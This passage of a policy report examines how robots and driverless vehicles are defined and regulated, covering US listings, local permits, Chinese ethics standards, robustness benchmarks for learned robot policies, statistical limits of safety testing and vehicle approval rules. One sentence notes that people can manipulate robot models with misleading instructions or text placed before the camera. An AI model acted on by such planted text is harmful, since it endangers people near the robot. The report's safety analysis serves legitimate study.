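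The weight limit in the FCC's definition has little to do with these concerns, since a camera can record as well from a 1 kg robot as from a 50 kg one. The limit may be meant to exclude toys. It is also somewhat arbitrary because it counts the dock's weight. A 1.5 kg (3.3 lb) robot is under the limit by itself, but adding a 1 kg dock brings the total to 5.5 lb and puts it over.

The tests for a sensor and a network link are much closer to the feared harm, since a robot with neither can hardly spy on anyone from abroad. Even so, the figure of 200 kbps could miss some machines. A link of half that speed would need only 80 seconds to send a 1-megabyte floor plan:

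1 megabyte × 8 bits per byte ÷ 0.1 megabits per second = 80 seconds

Body shape matters more for takeover than for spying because it affects what a hijacker could do with the robot. Robbins notes that legged robots can climb stairs and cross ground that stops wheeled ones. But arms seem at least as important, because a hijacked robot needs them to open a valve or pick up a tool. Under the GUARD Act, only the limbs a robot uses to move around count, so the Act covers a robot dog with no arm but not a wheeled robot with two hands.

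Dependence on a foreign supplier is a property of the market, so inspecting a single robot cannot reveal it. According to Robbins, Chinese companies accounted for about 90% of the 13,000 to 16,000 humanoids shipped worldwide in 2025. AUVSI is worried by the comparison with drones. A single Chinese manufacturer, DJI, made 96% of the uncrewed aircraft that researchers detected in US airspace through late 2025. By then, police forces and companies had come to depend on these drones, so restricting them was expensive.

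Few Americans own a walking robot yet, so a ban would affect few people now and more each year. Robbins openly makes this argument for singling out walking robots, which is unrelated to how dangerous they are. It explains the GUARD Act's definition better than the theory that robots with two or four legs are best suited to spying.

### Objections to definitions by shape

The Foundation for American Innovation objects that definitions based on shape miss machines with the same weaknesses as those they cover. A two-armed robot on wheels can leak data or accept a hijacker's commands as easily as one on legs, yet the GUARD Act excludes it, along with six-legged robots. The foundation attributes this partly to the lack of an agreed way to grade autonomy, which leads legislators to use shape as a proxy. It also expects new body types to appear as robots become more autonomous, soon making definitions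 based on today's types outdated. The foundation has drafted alternative definitions, which this report discusses with other proposals to classify robots by autonomy and capability.

Robbins supports the GUARD Act but shares part of this objection, arguing that the risks depend on "function over form". Far more wheeled robots than walking ones already work in warehouses and in electronics and car factories, and the wheeled robots also map the buildings they work in. Several manufacturers, some of them Chinese, now sell humanoids on wheeled bases. Robbins asked Congress to find a way to cover wheeled robots too, and to protect allied countries such as Japan and Germany in every listing of robots.

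Some of AUVSI's members make robots that compete with Chinese ones, so they would gain from a broader ban. The point about wheels is still sound, because it concerns cameras, software and network links that anyone can check.

Robbins also argues for defining a category of machines rather than naming companies. Chinese robots have appeared in the American market under other brand names, and a company can restructure to escape a list. A robot's legs are harder to disguise than its manufacturer, but a manufacturer can evade the GUARD Act by putting the same upper body on wheels. Some already use wheels for ordinary commercial reasons.

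Six days after this testimony, the FCC listing covered wheeled robots too, but it made no exception for allies and applies to robots from Germany or Japan in the same way as to those from China. The listing thus corrected the GUARD Act's under-inclusion but is much more over-inclusive.

### Drones and robots classified by origin

The FCC had already taken this approach with drones. On 22 December 2025 it added all foreign-made drones and their critical components to the Covered List, whatever their weight or speed. A 240 g camera drone and a 20 kg crop sprayer belong to different classes under aviation rules, but the same ban covers both if they are made abroad.

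Within two weeks, according to Morrison Foerster, the FCC had exempted drones on a list approved by the Department of War (the renamed Department of Defense) and drones that qualify as American products. Both exemptions now run until 1 January 2028. The FCC later exempted toy drones too. This fits Schauer's pattern of broad rules and later exemptions, and here a maker loses sales while it waits for an exemption.

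For robots, the security agencies wrote the test for American products into the definition. A robot avoids the listing if it is made in the United States and domestic components account for more than 65% of its total component cost, a threshold that rises to 75% in 2029. Morrison Foerster says the component requirement does not apply to commercially available off-the-shelf products, which could exempt many consumer robots assembled in the United States. K&L Gates, citing the FCC's published answers, does not mention this exception.

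Sidley's *FCC Adds All Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026) observes that coverage "turns entirely on hardware provenance", even though the definition mentions AI model weights. It does not depend on who owns the manufacturer or who wrote the software. Suppose a Chinese-owned company builds a humanoid in Ohio from mostly American parts and installs a learned policy trained in Shenzhen. The robot is outside the FCC listing, even though the parent company could be under the legal duty Robbins describes. A humanoid built in Munich needs an exemption even if it runs American software.

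The GUARD Act would treat these two robots the other way round, because its test of origin is based on who controls the manufacturer. That test is better than the FCC's for judging who could misuse a robot, but the Act's test of shape is worse.

Only the Department of War can exempt a foreign-made robot, and makers must apply by 1 January 2028. According to Steptoe, the department considers security risks, the resilience of the supply chain and the applicant's commitment to manufacturing in the United States. Applicants must describe planned investment, hiring and factory space. These plans are relevant to dependence on foreign manufacturing, but they don't protect a robot's camera from hackers. The first exemptions went to products from the Swedish company Husqvarna, which makes robot lawn mowers, according to Vacuum Wars (2026).

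### Updates to robots already on sale

The FCC's rules would also have blocked changes to robots it had authorised before the listing. Sidley notes that, without further action, those robots could not have received even a minor security patch. A measure meant to prevent hacking would therefore have left known security holes open. On the same day, the FCC waived the prohibition until at least 1 January 2029 for software and firmware updates that reduce harm to consumers, but hardware changes remain barred.

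The waiver clearly suits a patch that closes a security hole. It is less clear how the waiver applies when a manufacturer sends its robots a new learned policy that lets them open doors. Such an update is meant to add an ability and could make a hijacked robot more dangerous, although a better policy arguably also causes fewer accidents. The change would not show up in any of the features that put the robot on the list.

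### Permits in San Mateo County

Local officials in California have singled out humanoids for other reasons. On 11 August 2026, the San Mateo County Board of Supervisors voted unanimously for a resolution on commercial humanoids (ABC7 News, 2026). It directs county staff to draft an ordinance requiring businesses to get a permit to use them. KQED's *San Mateo County Could Be First to Regulate Humanoid Robots* quotes the sponsor, Supervisor Ray Mueller, as saying permit data would help track job losses, fires and other safety problems. Mueller said the aim was not to prohibit the technology.

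Cartwright's *County supervisor wants to regulate humanoid robots* describes the proposal that went to the board, which covered "untethered, autonomous or semi-autonomous humanoid robots" in places such as restaurants and shops. Applicants would have to show that their robots have an emergency kill switch, meet sanitation and disability-access standards, and have no active recalls or pattern of catastrophic failure. A trained person would have to supervise each robot on site at all times. Since two-legged robots fall when they lose power, the staff may need to specify what the switch must do.

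Human shape is a poor proxy for the risk of battery fires, one of Mueller's main concerns. A lithium-ion battery burns the same way in a wheeled delivery robot as in a humanoid, so battery size would be a better criterion. Shape is a somewhat better proxy for job losses, since a robot with a human build can use counters, doors and tools designed for people. But robot arms already make coffee at San Francisco International Airport, according to KQED, and a permit system for humanoids would not record their effect on baristas.

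The supervision rule would affect safety more than the definition would. KQED reports that Tau Robotics, a San Francisco company, hires out humanoid cleaners for $30 an hour, with remote human operators supervising them. A company using the same arrangement in a San Mateo restaurant would also have to pay someone to stand nearby, which would remove much of the reason for using the robot.

### China's planned ethics standard

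The Chinese government is concerned with how people feel about humanoids. On 2 December 2026 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology announced a consultation on a plan for a mandatory national standard on the ethical design of humanoids. 周 and 张 (2026) report in *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求*, written for the state news agency Xinhua, that the ministry wants the standard because humanoids are moving quickly into elderly care, childcare and other close-contact work without uniform binding rules.

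Under the plan, a humanoid would have to indicate that it is a robot whenever it is switched on. It would need a one-touch control to turn off its emotional mode, and it would have to get the user's confirmation before intimate physical contact. Makers could not design it to encourage emotional dependence. The plan would also require automatic privacy protection in intimate settings, encrypted storage of biometric data, permanent destruction of data when an owner scraps the robot, and a tamper-proof identification code for each machine. *China wants humanoid robots to have a one-click off switch for emotions* (Stan, 2026) reports that the robot makers UBTech, Unitree and Agibot are helping to draft the standard. It is one of nine planned for humanoids, and others cover mechanical safety, electrical safety and data recording.

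Human shape is more closely related to harm here than in the American measures. A machine with a face and a voice may well be easier to mistake for a person, or to grow attached to, than a machine on tracks. According to Stan, the ministry also argues that existing standards overlook humanoids' human-like interaction and simulated emotion. But these are software capabilities that a robot pet or a talking speaker could also have. The data rules have even less to do with shape, because a robot vacuum with a camera also enters bedrooms.

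Two days earlier, China's Ministry of Science and Technology had issued guidelines with some of the same aims but a wider scope. Xinhua's *China releases ethical guidelines for intelligent robot research, development* (2026) reports that they apply to research and development on "intelligent robots" in general. Robots should carry clear markers of what they are and not imitate people in ways that could mislead. Those meant for children, elderly people or people with disabilities should not manipulate users' emotions or encourage over-reliance. A talking robot pet for a nursing home would fall within these guidelines but probably outside the humanoid standard, even if it ran the same learned conversation software as a humanoid.

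## Tests of robots run by learned models

Most of the thresholds in the earlier sections depend on a robot's body. To classify robots by what they can do, a regulator would need test results that still hold outside the laboratory. In 2025 and 2026, several research groups examined whether such results hold by testing learned robot models, changing one thing about the scene or the hardware, and testing again. Most of this work took place in simulation, where failures don't damage real robots.

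### From camera images to movements

The dominant design is the *vision-language-action model* (VLA), a learned policy that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. Liang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *CogACT2*, describe a deliberately simple one with 2.4 billion parameters. It works in a cycle:

1. The robot supplies four images: the current view from its main camera, one view from each wrist, and the main camera's view from a second earlier.
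2. A vision-language model, which its developers had already trained on images and text, turns the images and the instruction into a long series of vectors (lists of numbers).
3. A second network receives these vectors, the current position of the robot's hands, and a block of random numbers with room for 30 successive actions. For a robot with two grippers, each action consists of 20 numbers. Each gripper has three for its position, six for its orientation and one for how far it opens.
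4. The network estimates what the 30 actions should be, uses the estimate to remove some of the randomness from the block, and repeats this ten times.
5. The robot's controller turns the finished actions into motor commands, and the cycle starts again with new images.

The calculation takes about 93 milliseconds on one graphics card. To train the second network, the developers blend a recorded movement A₀ with random noise ε and have the network recover the original:

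A_τ = (1 − τ) × A₀ + τ × ε

Here τ runs from 0 (the recorded movement) to 1 (pure noise). In use, the network starts from noise, and the images and instruction determine which movement it produces.

Liang and colleagues trained their model on about 9,800 hours of robot demonstrations, many of them simulated. They added footage of human hands and 24 million still images, into which they drew virtual robots with computed target movements. For each benchmark, they trained the model for another day or two on examples of the tasks.

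None of these steps contains a map of the room or a rule about hot liquids. The model produces movements that resemble those in its training data, so the robot's performance depends heavily on how closely a new situation resembles that data.

### Changes to the scene

Many developers test their models on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks such as putting two moka pots on a stove. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that the test tasks are the same as the training tasks, apart from shifts in the objects' starting positions that are too small to see. A model can therefore get a high score by memorising movements.

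*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models before and after changing the camera's position, the arm's starting pose, the arrangement of the objects, the lighting, the wording of the instruction, the background or the image quality. The table gives success rates for four of those models and for a newer one from *ΔWAM* (2026).

| Model | No change | Camera moved | Different starting pose | Objects rearranged | Lighting changed | Instruction reworded |
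|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 94.2% | 15.8% | 6.6% | 70.4% | 79.6% | 61.0% |
| π0-fast | 85.5% | 66.4% | 24.8% | 70.3% | 73.0% | 63.3% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 59.7% | 37.2% | 77.1% | 85.8% | 81.5% |
| UniVLA | 95.2% | 4.3% | 50.3% | 34.3% | 59.1% | 71.8% |
| ΔWAM | 98.2% | 60.9% | 96.2% | 58.4% | 86.8% | 91.2% |

All five models controlled the same simulated arm, so a threshold based on mass, speed or force would put them in the same class. But with the camera moved, their success rates ranged from 4% to 66%. Scores on the unchanged tasks also predicted these rates poorly. π0 scored almost 9 points higher than π0-fast on the unchanged tasks, but π0-fast succeeded four times as often with the camera moved.

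A wrist camera was one design feature that helped. After the main camera moved, the version of OpenVLA-OFT with a wrist camera succeeded in 59.7% of attempts, compared with 16.8% for the version without one. A regulator could check for a wrist camera as easily as it could check a machine's weight, but the camera would guarantee very little about the robot's performance.

Rewording the instruction reduced success less than most other changes did, apparently because some models hardly use the instruction. When Fei and colleagues left it blank, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well as it had with the instruction on one of the four groups of tasks. When they replaced "pick up the alphabet soup" with "pick up the tomato sauce", or made similar swaps in other tasks, the models still tended to carry out the original task, and success fell almost to zero.

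Zhou and colleagues saw the same pattern in a model that had learned to put a bottle of salad dressing in a basket. When they took the bottle away, the model still reached for the bottle's usual place. It made nearly the same movements when the instruction was a meaningless string of letters. A robot that behaved this way in a kitchen could reach for a spot where someone had put their hand, and telling it to leave a knife alone might have no effect.

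Newer models have largely overcome some of these weaknesses. CogACT2 completes 99.4% of the original LIBERO tasks and 94.6% of the LIBERO-Plus ones. It scores 63.2% under the LIBERO-PRO changes, the best result in Liang and colleagues' comparison. They left out changes to the environment because that part of the test gave unstable results. They also built a test that keeps the scene fixed and varies only the instruction. CogACT2 succeeded every time on instructions that specified which action to perform, but in only 10.8% of attempts on instructions that specified the order for stacking objects. None of the nine models exceeded 15% on stacking order.

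### Changes to the robot

A robot's hardware also changes over its working life. Someone bumps a camera, the gripper pads wear down, or the owner bolts the arm to a different table. In *LIBERO-RIG*, Cui, Wang and colleagues (2026) simulated eleven such changes at five levels of severity and ran nine models through 881,500 attempts in total. The average success rate of the eight models that could attempt all the tasks fell from 93.2% to 91.4% at the mildest level, 76.7% at the middle level and 50.9% at the most severe.

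The averages combine very different results. X-VLA scored 97.6% on the unchanged setup and 96.8% when the researchers misaligned the camera's coordinates with the arm's, but only 29.5% when they mounted the main camera elsewhere. The researchers suggest that X-VLA tolerates misalignment because it outputs the position the hand should reach, which lets it keep correcting the error. Most of the other models output small steps from the current position, so their errors can add up.

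Extra training helped only with the problems it covered. Training OpenVLA-OFT on the LIBERO-Plus changes raised its success rate with a remounted camera from 59.0% to 78.7%. With misaligned coordinates, which leave the images unchanged, the retrained version succeeded 66.3% of the time, compared with 67.3% for the original. A maker who trains a robot for a known safety test may likewise raise its score on that test with little improvement elsewhere.

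*LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models under 22 disturbances, including blurred images, delayed commands and unnecessary clauses in the instruction. Success rates fell from 79–97% to 40–63%. Two models that both scored 95% without disturbances differed by almost 8 points with them. Adding a single unnecessary clause reduced two models' success rates nearly to zero, while the other five models kept at least 60% of their normal success rate. Delaying commands by five time steps, a quarter of a second at LIBERO's usual rate, cut every model's success rate by more than half.

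The two groups got opposite results from one pair of similar tests. Both added random errors of up to about 5 cm to the hand position that the arm reports to the model. Cui and colleagues found practically no effect on π0.5, a successor to π0, which scored 96.8% with the errors and 96.9% without them. In Chen and colleagues' test, none of the seven models, which included π0.5, kept more than 51% of its usual success rate. The groups may have inserted the errors or connected the models to the simulator differently. A law that set a pass mark would have to specify such details, because the same model could pass one group's test and fail the other's.

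Figures for real robots are scarcer, but they vary just as much from task to task. In July 2026, Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2, a vision-language-action model that can control a whole humanoid. In the company's results (Utomo 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2*), the Apollo 2 humanoid picked up objects from a shelf in 76.3% of attempts and from the floor in 45.7%. With five-fingered hands, it succeeded in 92% of attempts to unscrew a light bulb but only 36% of attempts to screw one in. Both light-bulb tests used the same robot and model parameters.

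Simulated scores don't reliably match real ones either. The company's planning model, Gemini Robotics ER 2, chooses the steps of a task and leaves the movements to a VLA. It scored 60.0% when directing a real robot and 42.9% when directing a simulated one. The simulation underestimated real performance in this case, but a regulator can't assume that simulations always will.

### Recognising danger

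*SafeVLA-Bench* (2026) counts violations of safety limits, such as a limit on contact force, separately from task success. A robot can do damage while completing a task, or fail harmlessly by closing its gripper on empty air. The model OpenVLA-7B broke one of these limits in 12.5% of attempts on one group of LIBERO tasks and 13% on another.

Contact force is fairly easy to measure, but many household dangers depend on what an object is and who is nearby. In *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025), most of whom work at Google DeepMind, tested whether general-purpose AI models recognise such dangers.

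The researchers started from injury records that about 100 US hospitals with emergency departments supply to a national database. In one record, a three-year-old had a pill from his grandmother's pill case in his mouth. An AI model turned each record into a short scenario and proposed something a robot or digital assistant might do, such as alerting the grandmother. A second model could criticise the draft, and the first then revised it. Five people answered the test questions for each scenario, and the researchers discarded scenarios on which the five disagreed too much.

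In the second part of the test, a video generator turned injury records into clips of five to ten seconds in which a safe situation becomes dangerous. The third part gave the AI model generated images and a written list of the robot's physical limits, based on categories in industrial robot standards. The model had to point to the objects that the robot could handle. In one example, the robot may lift up to 10 kg with one arm, must use both arms for 10 to 20 kg, and may not lift anything heavier.

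| Part of the test | Size | What the model had to judge | Results in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written scenarios | 319 | The likeliest injury, its severity, and the effect of the proposed action | Three leading models averaged 92.3% on the type of injury; the best score on the effect of the action was 74% |
| Videos | 287 | Whether someone could get hurt, and the last moment to prevent it | Gemini 2.5 Pro misjudged that moment by 0.75 seconds on average |
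| Images with physical limits | 164 | Which objects the robot may handle | Models broke the limits in 38.6% to 75% of cases |

The models were much better at recognising a danger in a written description than in a video. GPT-5's accuracy was 40 points lower on video and Claude Opus 4.1's was 27 points lower. A robot sees its surroundings through cameras, so a written safety test would probably overstate how well it recognises danger.

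Every image in the test contained at least one object that the robot was not allowed to handle, and a single point on such an object counted as a violation, so the violation rates of 38.6% to 75% are not accident rates. The rates also do not seem to reflect a fundamental limit. After the researchers gave one of Google's robotics models extra training that included just 200 examples of this task, it violated the restrictions less often than any of the major models.

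Scores on tests of this kind have since risen sharply. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, July 2026) presents results for following physical safety instructions and for noticing people nearby. Utomo gives the figures.

| Model | Followed safety instructions | Human proximity (1 metre) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Robotics ER 2 | 97.9% | 93.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 95.9% | 77.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.4% | 83.4% |
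| Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 | 47.2% | 51.1% |

The 97.9% figure may not come from the same test as the 2025 violation rates, so it would be wrong to read them as a single trend. The score for ER 1.6 shows the risk of relying on a maker's description. Google had introduced ER 1.6 a few months earlier as its "safest robotics model to date", but it followed fewer than half the safety instructions in the later test.

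Even the best of these scores falls far short of what engineers expect of a conventional safety function. Suppose a person approaches a robot once an hour, and every error in the proximity test means the robot misses someone. At 93%, it would miss 70,000 people in a million hours. A stop function at performance level b, the minimum for the weakest class of industrial robot, has at most 10 dangerous failures in that time. The comparison is rough because test scenes may be harder than an ordinary working day, a robot can look again a moment later, and a failed stop function may stay broken until someone repairs it. But these factors are unlikely to explain a difference of several thousand times.

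### How much testing a safety claim needs

Suppose a robot has an unknown probability *p* of failing dangerously on each movement, and a tester observes *n* independent movements without a failure. The probability of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − p) is almost equal to −p, so

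p ≈ 3 / n

After 3,000 trials without a failure, a robot's failure rate could still be as high as 0.1%, which would mean ten failures a day if it makes 10,000 movements a day.

| Clean trials | Upper bound on failure rate | Failures still possible at 10,000 movements a day |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.6% | 60 a day |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 a day |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 a day |
| 11 million | 0.00003% | 1 a year |

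One robot making about 10,000 movements a day would need three years to make 11 million. To show that a robot fails less than once in a given period, a tester has to watch it for three such periods without a failure. A single failure raises the upper bound on the failure rate from 3/n to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of trials. At 10,000 movements a day, one failure in 3,000 trials is compatible with as many as 16 failures a day.

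Published tests on physical robots are far smaller. *LEASH* (2026) describes a method for keeping robots safe when a general-purpose AI model plans their actions. The researchers ran each model 13 times on a real robot using this method, and Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 4 Argon, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra caused no harm. For so few runs, the exact formula gives an upper bound of 21% on the rate of harm, so any of these four could still cause harm in about one run in five. Thirteen runs were enough to expose a very unsafe system, since Grok 4.7 caused harm in 5 of them and hit both the tabletop and a camera on the robot's wrist. Larger physical tests are expensive partly because of such collisions. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) reports that testers stopped one evaluation, in which a frontier model controlled a robot's hand directly, after the model damaged the hardware.

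The bound also depends on the trials being independent, which trials in the same room are not. Suppose a tester runs 300 trials in each of ten kitchens and sees no failures, but whether the robot fails depends entirely on the kitchen. The 3,000 trials then amount to ten, and the robot could still fail in up to 26% of kitchens. The tester would need more kitchens, rather than more trials in the same ten, to reduce that figure.

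A new setting makes the bound invalid because *p* is the failure rate under the tested conditions. Suppose a robot passes 3,000 trials with its camera in the right place, and once in use the camera is out of position 2% of the time. If the robot then fails as often as π0 did after Fei and colleagues moved the camera, 84.2% of the time, its overall failure rate is about 1.8%, or 18 times the bound:

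0.98 × 0.1% + 0.02 × 84.2% ≈ 1.8%

The π0 failures were unfinished tasks, and only some of them would be dangerous on a real robot. But they show that a rare change of conditions can account for nearly all of a robot's failures. The bound also does not hold when someone deliberately chooses conditions that cause errors, and people can manipulate robot models with misleading instructions or text placed in front of the camera.

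An update has a similar effect, because the old trials measured a policy that the robot no longer runs. Gao and colleagues therefore treat retrained parameters as candidates that developers have to validate before release. At one trial a minute, day and night, 30,000 trials take three weeks, so a maker that updates its robots every month would spend most of the month testing. It could test many robots at once, or run some of the trials in a simulator if it could show that simulated failures match real ones. Car companies have an easier task because their vehicles accumulate millions of miles in ordinary use.

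### What a separate safety layer can stop

Engineers reply that nobody needs to know how often the model errs if a conventional safety layer prevents its errors from hurting people. They rely on measures such as the power and force limiting used on strong industrial arms, or a scanner that stops the arm when a person comes close.

The argument is strong for the harms it covers. At performance level d, a force limiter fails dangerously no more than about once in 114 years of continuous use. Engineers can establish that figure from the limiter's components and circuits, so it still holds when the robot moves to a new kitchen or gets a model update.

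A safety layer of this kind can prevent only harms that show up in what its sensors measure, usually force, speed, position and distance.

| What the robot does | What the sensors register | Can the layer prevent the harm? |
|---|---|---|
| Presses a worker's hand against a table | High force | Yes |
| Swings towards someone who walks up | A short distance | Yes, if the sensor covers that side |
| Hands a child somebody else's pills | A light object and a slow movement | No |
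| Puts drain cleaner among the soft drinks | A light object and a slow movement | No |
| Leaves a pan on a lit stove and goes away | Nothing unusual | No, unless the stove has its own cut-off |

The last three are ordinary cases. According to Jindal and colleagues, more than half of preventable deaths in the United States typically happen at home, and the leading causes are falls, poisoning, burns, choking and drowning. A machine could cause most of these without pushing anyone hard. In a factory, where crushing and impact are the main dangers from a robot arm, a conventional layer covers much more of the risk.

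Stopping can also be the wrong response. Liang and colleagues tested their model on pouring water from a kettle. If a scanner freezes the arm mid-pour because a child has run up, the kettle stays tilted and water keeps pouring out. The safe action is to turn the kettle upright before stopping, but a simple stop function has no data on what the gripper is holding.

A maker could cover some of these cases by adding a second learned model to monitor for danger. Google DeepMind is moving in this direction. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes combining traditional physical safety measures with AI safeguards, and a new benchmark that measures whether the planning model refuses unsafe actions and asks for human help when it is uncertain. A monitoring model could recognise the pills, but its reliability would again have to be estimated from trials,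 subject to the 3/n bound and all its conditions. In Europe, it might also need outside assessment as a learned safety function.

Google DeepMind does not present its models as a substitute for a conventional safety layer. The models are meant to stop work when a person enters their operating area, but *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* warns that this is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), the documentation for the model that scored 97.9% on safety instructions, prohibits using the model for safety-critical work, including in any setting where a malfunction could foreseeably injure someone.

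## Driverless vehicles: approval by driving performance

Vehicle law has traditionally dealt with the car and the driver separately. One set of rules covered equipment such as brakes and seat belts, while drivers had to pass a road test of about half an hour to get a licence. The road test is a crude capability-based threshold. In a driverless car the software does the driving, so whoever approves the car has to judge how it drives as well as how it is built.

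### The SAE levels

SAE International, an engineers' association, grades driving features from Level 0 to Level 5 in its standard J3016.

| Level | What the feature does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gives warnings or brakes briefly | Drives |
| 1 | Steers or controls the speed | Does the rest of the driving |
| 2 | Steers and controls the speed | Stays alert and ready to take over at all times |
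| 3 | Drives in specified conditions | Sits in the driver's seat and takes over on request |
| 4 | Drives in specified conditions | Nothing, while those conditions last |
| 5 | Drives in all conditions | Nothing |

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, places General Motors' Super Cruise and Ford's BlueCruise at Level 2 and the robotaxis of Waymo, a sister company of Google, at Level 4 (*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026). Level 3 cars are very rare, and Level 5 cars don't exist yet.

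A feature's level records what its maker designed it to do, not how well it drives. A motorway feature that drives 100,000 miles between mistakes is at Level 2 if its maker tells owners to keep watching the road. A campus shuttle that travels at 10 miles an hour with nobody supervising it is at Level 4, even if it gets stuck twice a day. A law that applied from Level 3 upwards would cover the shuttle but not the motorway feature, even though the motorway feature drives better.

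This makes some sense, because the motorway feature has a person to correct it. But people supervise badly. IIHS warns that the monotony wears down their attention and that many trust the system too much. Like the intended use of a medical device, the SAE level also lets a maker avoid stricter rules, in this case by keeping a person nominally in charge. The level is a good guide to who is responsible for the driving, but not to how dangerous the car is.

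### The operating domain

A Level 4 feature works only within its *operating domain* (engineers say "operational design domain"), the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions the maker designed it for. Where the law requires a permit, the regulator approves the domain along with the car.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) limits driverless vehicles partly by mapping where they may operate. A map held by the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) shows the area in Northern California that the DMV approved for Waymo on 21 November 2025. Until then, Waymo had to stay on the San Francisco Peninsula and in San Jose in the north of the state, and mostly within the Los Angeles city limits in the south, according to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*.

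A test result holds only for the conditions tested, so the regulator can approve a vehicle for those conditions alone. Geographic limits are easy to enforce because the car can track its location. Weather limits are harder. To avoid driving in fog, for example, the car must first detect it, which depends on its sensors and perhaps on a learned component.

Under rules that the DMV adopted on 28 April 2026, makers must test with a safety driver and then without one before they can apply for a deployment permit. *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles* (Fredly, 2026) gives the distance for each testing stage as 50,000 miles for light vehicles and 500,000 miles for heavy ones. A vehicle's weight, which is a design feature, therefore determines how much evidence of good driving its maker has to collect.

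Fifty thousand miles is very little evidence of safety. Human drivers in the cities where Waymo operates are involved in about 3.77 injury crashes per million miles. By the 3/n bound, 50,000 miles without an injury crash shows only that the rate is below 60 per million, which is 16 times the human rate. A maker would need about 800,000 miles without an injury crash to lower the bound to the human rate. Like the half-hour examination, the mileage requirement screens out terrible drivers, but other evidence is needed to show that a vehicle is safe.

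### The Automated Vehicles Act 2024

Under Great Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle satisfies the "self-driving test" if its maker designed or adapted it to travel autonomously using one of its features, and if it can do so "safely and legally". A vehicle travels autonomously when its own equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring it with a view to intervening immediately, so Level 2 features do not qualify.

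The first half of the test is about the maker's intention, as the SAE levels are, but the second half is about performance. The authorisation also sets an operating domain by specifying where and in what circumstances the feature may drive.

The Act requires ministers to set the required degree of safety in a statement of safety principles. The principles must aim to ensure that authorised vehicles are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and that the roads are safer with these vehicles than without them. British courts know this standard well, because the offence of careless driving consists of falling below what they would expect of a competent and careful driver. But courts apply it to one person's act after the event, whereas a ministry has to apply it in advance to software that will drive millions of miles.

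The Act became law in May 2024, but the authorisation scheme needs detailed regulations before it can operate. In June 2025 the government said it would let companies run small pilots of driverless taxi and bus services from spring 2026 and implement the full Act, including the authorisation scheme, in the second half of 2027.

### The United Nations regulation

Most countries outside North America base their vehicle rules on regulations agreed at the United Nations. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that the UN's vehicle standards forum approved the first global rules for fully automated driving systems on 24 June 2026. One set, UN Regulation No. 185, is for countries where an authority approves each type of vehicle before sale and other countries in the same agreement recognise the approval. The other, Global Technical Regulation No. 26, comes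 under a separate agreement that includes the United States, where makers certify their own vehicles.

In a treaty notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave the member countries six months to object to Regulation No. 185. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation will count as adopted and enter into force at the end of January 2027. A country that objects, or gives notice that it will not start applying the regulation then, is not bound from that date. UN News had expected the new rules to take effect sooner, in about a month.

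Older UN regulations mostly deal with vehicle parts. A Council of the EU list of proposed amendments includes rules on heavy-vehicle braking, car brakes and the anchorages that hold seat belts to the vehicle's body. A laboratory can test whether an anchorage holds by pulling on it with a set force, and the result won't vary by location or change with a software update.

There are far too many traffic situations to test a driving system in all of them, so the regulation puts more weight on how the manufacturer reasons about safety. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), which reproduces reports of the negotiations, the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group explained that the regulation relies more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in use than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*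 (2026) also contrasts this approach with a single fixed performance figure.

A *safety case* is a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is free from unreasonable risk. For example, a maker that claims its cars will not enter a closed lane might argue that they recognise cones and closure signs from 150 metres away and stop when they are unsure. It would have to support each step with results from simulations, test tracks and public roads. According to Connected Automated Driving, a European website on the subject, the January 2026 draft also requires makers to show that their test methods, including the simulator, are credible. A maker therefore cannot assume that simulated cones behave like real ones.

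Auditors check both the car and the manufacturer's *safety management system*, the procedures it uses to look for hazards and control risk from development to everyday use. Once the cars are on the road, the manufacturer must monitor them and report critical and significant occurrences to the authorities. Each car must also record safety-relevant data.

A driverless vehicle must drive at least as well as a competent human driver, but it is not obvious how a maker would show this. In May 2026 the United Kingdom proposed that makers should explain how they determine and apply the standard. The proposal, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026), would allow for national differences and for approaches based on either a reference driver or behaviour.

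A reference driver is a simple model of a person. Suppose the model driver takes 0.75 seconds to react and then brakes at 7 m/s². At 50 km/h (13.9 m/s), the distance needed to stop is

13.9 × 0.75 + 13.9² / (2 × 7) ≈ 10.4 + 13.8 = 24.2 metres

In an example with invented figures, a pedestrian steps out 25 metres ahead and the model driver stops in time, so the automated car must too. If the pedestrian is only 20 metres away, the model driver hits them at about 28 km/h, and the automated car must not hit them any faster. This method turns a vague standard into one an engineer can calculate. It works best for sudden conflicts. Steering past a row of cones into a work zone is not a matter of reacting too slowly, so to judge that kind of error an assessor would need a description of what competent drivers do at roadworks.

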